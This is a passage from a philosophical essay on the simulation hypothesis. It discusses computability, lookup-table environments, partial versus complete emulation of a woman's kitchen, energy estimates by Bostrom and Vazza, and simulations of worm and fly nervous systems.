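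Even if physics were uncomputable, we could still be in a simulation, because, as Aaronson points out, the simulators might have machines more powerful than Turing machines. Uncomputable physics would be a bigger problem for the kitchen story, where the environment is supposed to be an ordinary computation.

### Universes that compute universes

If a universe does obey the thesis, one can ask which other universes could compute it. Wolpert divides a universe into a computer, with state $n$, and its environment, with state $w$. A function $g$ gives the later state of both:

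$$g(t, w_0, n_0) = (w_t, n_t).$$

The physical Church-Turing thesis holds if a program can compute $g$. Wolpert also defines a *reverse* thesis, which holds if the universe can run any program, given a suitable initial state. His *simulation lemma* is that a universe where the reverse thesis holds can simulate any universe where the physical thesis holds. This follows because some program can compute the second universe's $g$, and the first universe can run any program.

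It seems to follow that a universe could simulate itself, but then its computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. Wolpert avoids the regress with a theorem of Stephen Kleene's. For any computable function $f(w, n)$, there is a program $n^*$ that gives the result $f(w, n^*)$ when it runs on the input $w$. In other words, a program can make use of its own complete description. An instruction in English can do something similar:

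Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with a copy of it, although it doesn't contain an endless series of smaller copies. Now let $f$ be the universe's own $g$ for a fixed time $\Delta t$. Kleene's theorem supplies a program that takes the initial state of the environment and computes

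$$g(\Delta t, w_0, n^*),$$

which is the state of the whole universe at $\Delta t$, including the computer that runs the program.

The computer can't use such a program to compute the state of its world in advance. Suppose the emulated woman has a laptop running the program and asks it for the state of her world at noon. If the laptop finished before noon and kept the answer, its memory at noon would contain the answer, so the answer would have to contain itself and a description of everything else. The laptop has to finish after noon, perhaps the following year, and its answer includes the half-finished calculation that was in its memory at noon. Wolpert's result differs from ordinary self-reference because the answer includes the calculation the laptop was actually performing. A universal machine that receives its own description and an input $w$ computes what it would do with $w$ alone,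 not what it is actually doing.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions: time moves in steps, the universe is deterministic and not quantum, the environment has finitely many states, and the computer's memory can grow without limit. Wolpert stresses that he doesn't assume our own universe obeys either thesis. He sketches how an isolated region of it might, if one groups its physical states into coarse classes that follow a deterministic rule. This is a demanding condition, and even in the toy room, recording only whether it was cold or warm made the next state unpredictable.

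Wolpert's argument depends heavily on the computer's growing memory. One of Aaronson's readers, Cesna, argued that a computer can't simulate as many particles as it is made of in full detail and in real time. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* that a computer smaller than its universe, and subject to the same laws, would exhaust its resources. Neither claim contradicts Wolpert, because he allows the computer as much memory and time as it needs. The engineers face this problem only if they want the emulated environment to include the server.

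Wolpert adds that if we simulated ourselves, it would be meaningless to ask which instance was really us. His theorems can't be evidence for this, because he decided at the outset not to distinguish real universes from simulated ones.

### A finite morning needs only a finite table

Even if the woman's kitchen does contain something no program can compute, the engineers could in principle give her exactly the same morning. Her brain is already a program, so at each step it receives one of finitely many signals and sends one of finitely many signals, and the morning has finitely many steps. To give her that morning, the environment only has to send her brain the right signal after each sequence of actions she might have taken so far.

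For the toy controller, with the room starting at temperature 1, two steps need six replies.

| What the controller has done | Temperature it then receives |
|---|---|
| on | 2 |
| off | 0 |
| on, on | 3 |
| on, off | 1 |
| off, on | 1 |
| off, off | 0 |

With one bit of action per step, there are two histories after one step, four after two, and so on. For 100 steps the total is

$$2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{100} = 2^{101} - 2 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{30}.$$

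A table of the environment's replies would be enormous but finite, and a program can contain any finite table and look up the entries. The replies are therefore computable even if the environment's physics isn't. For example, if a neighbour correctly says whether each of 100 difficult programs ever stops, the answers form a list of 100 yeses and noes. Some program prints that list, even if nobody can tell which one.

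So no experiment the woman could do in a finite life would prove that her world was uncomputable. For someone with a biological brain, the argument also assumes that only finitely many differences between nerve signals matter, which is plausible because nerves are noisy.

Neel Krishnaswami asked Aaronson whether the physical Church-Turing thesis is vacuous if the universe is finite. For a single finite system, it more or less is, since a lookup table can always reproduce its behavior. The thesis has content when it means that one rule works for systems of every size and for any length of time.

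The argument doesn't give the engineers a way to find the table. To fill it in by experiment, they would have to return the real kitchen to its initial state about $10^{30}$ times. If the kitchen's physics is uncomputable, they may also have no theory that supplies the entries. The argument also doesn't cover an endless life. If the neighbour came every day forever and answered the question for program $n$ on day $n$, a table could cover any finite number of visits, but no program could produce the answers for all of them.

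If the environment is random, each entry has to be a probability, and its digits might be uncomputable. A rounded probability is enough. Suppose each reply is one of two signals, and the engineers round every probability to within $10^{-20}$. Over 100 steps, the rounding changes the chance of any outcome by at most $100 \times 10^{-20} = 10^{-18}$, a difference the woman could never detect.

A deterministic woman who receives fixed replies uses only 100 entries on the actual run, and the rest concern things she doesn't do. Because of those other entries, the complete lookup table does better than a recording: it would respond correctly whatever she did. But it doesn't emulate the kitchen, since it has no part corresponding to the orange that affects a part corresponding to the table top. If her husband is in the kitchen, the lookup table contains everything he would say to her, but no part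 of it computes his thoughts. A functionalist who cares about inner organisation has no reason to believe that the husband is there. The argument shows that a program can supply an environment that is complete *at her interface*, which is much less than a complete environment.

### Why Marchal thinks the environment isn't computable

Faizal and colleagues use uncomputable physics to argue against simulation. Marchal argues for uncomputable physics by assuming that we are machines. He thinks that if a digital replacement for a brain would work, no program can compute the whole physical environment.

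His teleporter illustrates the idea. Suppose machines duplicate the traveller to Washington and Moscow, then duplicate each copy in the same way, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 diaries, each with its own sequence of ten cities. A short program could list them all, but no program could predict which diary the traveller will end up with. If the process went on forever, there would be more infinite diaries than programs, so almost every traveller would see an uncomputable sequence of cities, one that no program generates, even though every machine involved follows a program.

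Marchal applies this to physics through the universal dovetailer, where the proportions among computations are supposed to determine what the woman should expect next. The computations that pass through her present state match in how they represent her brain down to her substitution level, but differ in the details beneath it. Her physical environment is then what she sees because all of these computations support her experience at once, rather than the output of any one program. Marchal regards quantum randomness as the sort of thing one should find by looking closely enough.

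The proportions themselves may be uncomputable, because no program can determine in general which other programs will ever reach a given state. But Araújo's reply about quantum gravity applies here too. There may be another way to calculate the proportions, but nobody knows, because nobody has worked them out. Unless the physical universe is large enough to run the dovetailer, the argument also relies on the last of Marchal's eight steps, the movie graph argument. Anyone who thinks that the woman's mind depends on her particular server can reject that step.

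If Marchal is right, engineers could still give the woman a typical morning by using a program with a source of random numbers. He himself assumes that a computer can emulate the traveller's surroundings well enough that she won't notice for some time. His conclusion is a bigger problem for those who imagine the woman and her world as a single program that nobody needs to run. He agrees that no machine has to run it, but he denies that any single program is her world unless her generalised brain is the entire universe.

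## How much of the world would have to be emulated?

Nobody could fill in the lookup table that would give the woman the right signal whatever she did, and tracking every particle in her kitchen would take too much computation. Engineers would want a simpler environment, with just enough in it for her to spend an ordinary morning there. We can call an environment *complete* if it contains everything the real one would, whether or not anybody looks, and *partial* if it contains only what is needed to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything wrong.

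Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that a partial environment would be enough. The program could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and reduce distant stars to the few properties we can observe from here. Large objects in inhabited places might need continuous simulation, but the program could add microscopic detail when somebody was about to look. The woman's orange would always have a weight, a smell and a peel that tears, but the program would simulate its cells only when she was about to examine it under a microscope.

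Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing needed to emulate a brain. One scales up from the computing it takes to copy how the retina sharpens contrast, and comes to about $10^{14}$ operations a second. The other, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, comes to $10^{16}$ or $10^{17}$. Both would be too low if the substitution level were much finer than the synapse. For all the humans who have ever lived, he multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each and arrives at $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations. His factors give about ten times that, but the error hardly matters, because a computer with the mass of a planet, at his figure of $10^{42}$ operations a second, would still finish in about 15 microseconds.

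He gives no separate figure for the surroundings. Human senses take in at most about $10^8$ bits a second, so he treats the computing needed to simulate sensory events as negligible and concludes that brains would account for most of the total. At that rate, everything the woman senses in four hours would fit into 180 gigabytes. But the size of a signal is a poor guide to how much computing it takes to work out. For example, whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a single bit, but finding it can take an enormous amount of computing. Simulating the surroundings takes little computing only if the program rarely has to answer questions like that.

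### How long a given precision lasts

Marchal's argument requires much less emulation than Bostrom's. In its sixth step, the traveller only has to be unable to tell the emulated Moscow from the real one for some finite time, which Marchal says will be longer if the description is finer. Even if the emulation soon breaks down, each copy will already have found herself in one city or the other.

For a chaotic environment, one can calculate how long a given precision lasts, if "lasts" means that the emulation stays close to the original. Suppose the engineers store every quantity to $b$ binary places, so the initial error is about $2^{-b}$. Errors grow as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ measures how chaotic the system is, and the engineers will tolerate an error of $2^{-10}$, or about a thousandth. The emulation then stays close enough until

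$$t = \frac{(b-10)\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

Each extra bit therefore adds $\ln 2/\lambda$ of time. If $\lambda$ is 1 per second, 50 bits last about 28 seconds and 100 bits about 62. To follow the original kitchen for four hours, the engineers would need nearly 21,000 bits for every quantity, and they would have to do all their arithmetic to that precision, since rounding errors grow too. A computer could store such numbers, at under three kilobytes each, but the engineers would have no hope of measuring the real kitchen to 6,000 decimal places to get them.

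The woman doesn't need this. Suppose that after half a minute the steam over her coffee curls left, while in the original kitchen it would have curled right. She can't see the original kitchen, and steam curling left is normal. She can compare the emulation only with what she remembers, so the starting state has to include the chip in the blue bowl. After that, any course that her kitchen might have taken will do. Aaronson makes the related point that hypothetical beings who simulate our universe needn't reconstruct its initial conditions, because they choose them. Neukart and colleagues likewise think that a simulation could imitate the laws of our universe without reproducing even parts of it.

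So the formula gives the time when the emulation diverges from its original, but Marchal is interested in when the traveller notices something wrong. She might notice much later, or never, depending on how the program handles the digits it doesn't have. Suppose a computer that keeps 50 binary places runs the chaotic doubling rule. Each step shifts the digits to the left and leaves a gap at the end. If the computer fills the gaps with zeros, then after 50 steps the number is exactly 0 and stays there, and an inhabitant of that world would see everything stop. If the computer fills the gaps with random digits, the number keeps varying as it should indefinitely, following the course of another starting number that had the same first 50 digits.

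A kitchen is much harder to emulate correctly than this rule. Small rounding errors might all push in one direction and make the clock's pendulum swing a little higher every day. The engineers can let the emulation diverge from the original as long as it still obeys the laws she expects it to obey.

### Microscopes, diaries and laptops

A program can create detail on demand most easily if nobody checks the detail twice. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) compares this to computer games that create parts of their world as the player reaches them. A game can use a fixed formula to generate the rocks at a place from its coordinates, which produces the same rocks on every visit without storing them. The woman's program could produce the cells of her orange in the same way. But if she scratches one of the cells and photographs it, the program has to store the scratch. Every record she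 keeps also restricts what the program can invent later. If she photographs a patch of peel on Monday and it goes mouldy on Thursday, the photograph has to be compatible with the mould.

Bostrom recognises that a simulation can't make up the output of some instruments, such as computers, which people build so that unobserved microscopic events produce results they can verify. Suppose the woman asks her laptop for the two prime factors of a long number. She can check the answer by multiplying them, so the server has to find the real factors. Unless it knows a better method, that takes as much computing as the laptop would have used. Bostrom therefore expects a simulation to represent computers continuously, down to their individual logic elements. He adds in a note that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing than simulating our nervous systems.

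In a comment on a post by Aaronson, a reader who signed as Sabine asked how a program could consistently supply the right answers without simulating the whole universe. She suggested that anyone who worked this out should tell climate scientists, whose models could use the help. Climate scientists have to get our own planet right, while the woman will accept any believable weather tomorrow. This difference probably matters less over a lifetime, because she could notice wrong long-run averages if she remembers what summers used to be like. Those averages are mostly what climate scientists are after, and they still have trouble with clouds too small for their grids.

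It is also hard to tell in advance what a program can leave out. Whether a storm reaches her town may depend on small movements of air weeks earlier. A program that kept everything that might affect her would end up simulating the whole atmosphere. A program that simulated less could make up a storm, but it might not match barometer readings she had already taken.

Bostrom's solution is for the program to monitor what everybody believes and prepare the view when somebody is about to look through a microscope. If people notice a mistake anyway, a director can edit their brains, or go back a few seconds and run the scene differently. In the FAQ he adds that the simulators could read a person's sensory neurons and anticipate where she will look next.

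These measures would work, but they change what the engineers are emulating. A kitchen that reads the woman's beliefs needs a far wider interface with her brain than the original kitchen had, and one that rewrites them does more than simulate a kitchen. Suppose she notices that the mould has no spores and the director removes the thought. Her brain's next state then no longer follows from its last state and its inputs by the rules the engineers copied from her. By Chalmers's standard, the server is now running a different program, which emulates a woman who can't retain certain discoveries. Rewinding the emulation a few seconds would leave her brain's rules unchanged, but she may already have had the experience the director wanted to prevent, as with the cancelled episodes in Regehr's Time Warp example.

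A partial environment is therefore a better test of what a mind requires if it never needs such repairs. Such an environment would probably have to be more detailed than Bostrom suggests.

### Other people

If the woman is alone, the server only has to keep her observations consistent. If her husband is across the table, he sees the back of the same orange. If he mentions a bruise there, she has to find it when she turns the orange round. The simplest way to do this is to store one orange and work out both views from it. This is already a small model of a world, and it has to include at least every detail the two of them can compare.

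The people closest to an emulated mind may take more computation than anything else in its surroundings. Bostrom considers simulations with a few full minds, in which everyone else is a "shadow-person" with only enough detail to fool them. He points out that it isn't clear how much less computation shadow-people would need, or whether anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. A shadow-person who says good morning in the street needs very little computation. One who has to be a convincing husband over forty years of marriage might need most of what a real husband's mind has, in which case emulating one mind and its surroundings would mean emulating two minds.

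Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, thinks a partial environment won't work for several people who share a consistent world and do experiments in it, because the simulation would quickly become a model of the whole Earth down to very small scales. He sees no obvious physical limit on simulating a single brain and its hallucinations.

Vazza doesn't show that the whole world would have to be emulated. *Frontiers in Physics*, which published his paper, later published a commentary on it by Edge and Brown (2026) under the same title. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a blog post that presents the commentary's case, objects that he asserts this requirement without arguing for it. According to the post, a shared world needs to be coherent only where somebody is investigating it, so nothing has to compute the interior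 of the Earth while nobody is probing it.

A rough calculation supports the post, at least on storage. Eight billion people who each took in $10^8$ bits a second for a century would receive about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ bits in total. That is an upper limit on what they could compare, and Vazza's coarsest model of the Earth needs more than $10^{23}$ times as many. But what they receive has to be consistent, and nobody knows how much computing that would take. The laptop shows that it can sometimes take as much computing as the real thing.

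### What a complete environment would cost

Vazza's calculations give more useful estimates for complete environments. He assumes that the computer obeys known physics. He calculates the most information a region can hold using black-hole arguments like those behind Aaronson's estimate. Erasing a bit at temperature $T$ takes at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and he assumes the computer is as cold as empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

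| What the computer simulates | Finest detail | Bits | Least energy to encode them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | $10^{-33}$ cm | $3.5 \times 10^{124}$ | About $10^{30}$ times what the visible universe contains |
| The Earth | $10^{-33}$ cm | $9.8 \times 10^{74}$ | The whole mass of a star cluster, turned into energy |
| The Earth, coarsely | $10^{-21}$ cm | $1.65 \times 10^{51}$ | What the Sun gives off in two minutes |

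The length in the first two rows is the Planck length, far smaller than anything an experiment can probe. The coarser length comes from the most energetic neutrino detected so far, which had a wavelength of about $10^{-21}$ cm. Vazza argues that a simulation with a grid coarser than this would conflict with the detection.

The computer needs more than those two minutes of sunlight, because it also has to move the simulation forward. Light crosses $10^{-21}$ cm in about $4 \times 10^{-32}$ seconds, so Vazza requires more than $10^{31}$ updates of every bit for each simulated second. He assumes the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a tiny black hole. At the higher of the two working temperatures he considers, one simulated second takes $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ seconds, or about 1.3 million years (he writes 14 million, apparently by mistake). He also tries a much longer step of $10^{-20}$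 seconds, near the shortest interval that anyone has measured directly. One simulated second then takes between 40 and 10,000 seconds, and the computer uses power comparable to that released by colliding galaxy clusters or bright quasars.

The weak point in Vazza's argument is the neutrinos. Detecting one shows that a particle with a very short wavelength arrived, but not that anything computed each stretch of rock along its path at that resolution. A program could look up the chance that a neutrino of that energy gets through the Earth, draw a random number, and make the detector flash. Vazza grants elsewhere that the simulator could use modest resources to make up astronomers' data about everything beyond the Earth, and he suggests in a note that all scientists might be unconscious characters who report fake measurements. A simulator that can fake astronomical data could fake neutrino detections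 too. Bostrom replies in his FAQ that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point" because they assume a fully comprehensive simulation, and this reply is right as a defense of partial environments.

Vazza doesn't work out a figure for a complete kitchen, but by the formula he uses, a tonne of matter inside a sphere three metres in radius could hold up to about $8 \times 10^{46}$ bits. According to Vazza, Anders Sandberg once estimated that a realistic computer the size of Jupiter could store about $10^{47}$ bits, which would be just enough for the kitchen. The formula gives only an upper limit, though. A list of the kitchen's atoms, with 100 bits for each, would take only about $10^{31}$ bits.

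In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson argues that simulations made by our descendants would have to run on computers that fit inside our universe, so the simulated universes would presumably be smaller than ours, meaning they take fewer bits and operations to describe. If somebody is simulating us, they presumably live in a larger universe than the one we see, so they aren't our descendants. Some people try to avoid this conclusion by supposing that our universe is a low-resolution approximation, with distant galaxies barely filled in, but Aaronson finds such escapes "metaphysically confusing".

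They needn't confuse the engineers, who have a real kitchen and can say exactly what they left out of the copy. Godfrey-Smith asks why anyone running a simulation for research would make it total when they could keep it very local in space and time. One kitchen for one morning is very local in both, and the server can easily be larger than the part of the world it emulates.

The amount of computation matters only if a machine has to run the program. If none does, as a Platonist might say, there is no reason to leave out the interior of the Earth. A complete universe may even be the better candidate, because its laws and starting state could take fewer bits to specify than a single emulated kitchen with rules for what to show and when. The weighting that favours short programs would then give the complete universe more weight, although it would take far longer to run.

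### Worms and flies

Researchers have begun to connect models of real nervous systems to simulated bodies, though only for very small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long, and an adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (Zhao et al., 2024) models 136 of them and connects them to a soft body in a simulated fluid. The cell shapes and wiring came from measurements on real worms. A wiring map doesn't give the strength of each connection, so Zhao and colleagues adjusted the strengths until the model neurons' activity resembled recordings from living animals. The simulated worm then moved towards an attractive chemical in a zigzag, as real worms do.

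In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled the adult fruit fly brain with more than 125,000 neurons. They used a map of the connections in a real brain and predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They treated each neuron as a simple point and set the overall strength of the connections with a single adjustable number. The model had no body or surroundings. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, it correctly predicted neurons that living flies need to start feeding.

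Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built a detailed fly body that walks and flies in simulated surroundings. They controlled it with an artificial network trained to imitate the recorded movements of real flies, rather than a model of the fly brain's wiring. To put Shiu's brain into a body like this, somebody would have to supply the nerve cord that drives the legs and wings, because the brain map stops at the neck.

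How much body and world a model needs evidently depends on the behaviour. Predicting which neurons respond to sugar only required switching on some inputs and seeing which neurons fired. The worm's zigzag needs a body and a surrounding fluid, because what the worm smells next depends on where its last movement took it. A recording of smells couldn't replace them, for the same reason that recorded temperatures couldn't replace the toy room. But the simulated fluid could be very crude, with no molecules and nothing beyond the edge of the dish.

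None of these experiments tests whether anything is conscious. Searle and Chalmers could both predict that the simulated worm would reach the chemical, but they would still disagree about whether it experienced a smell.
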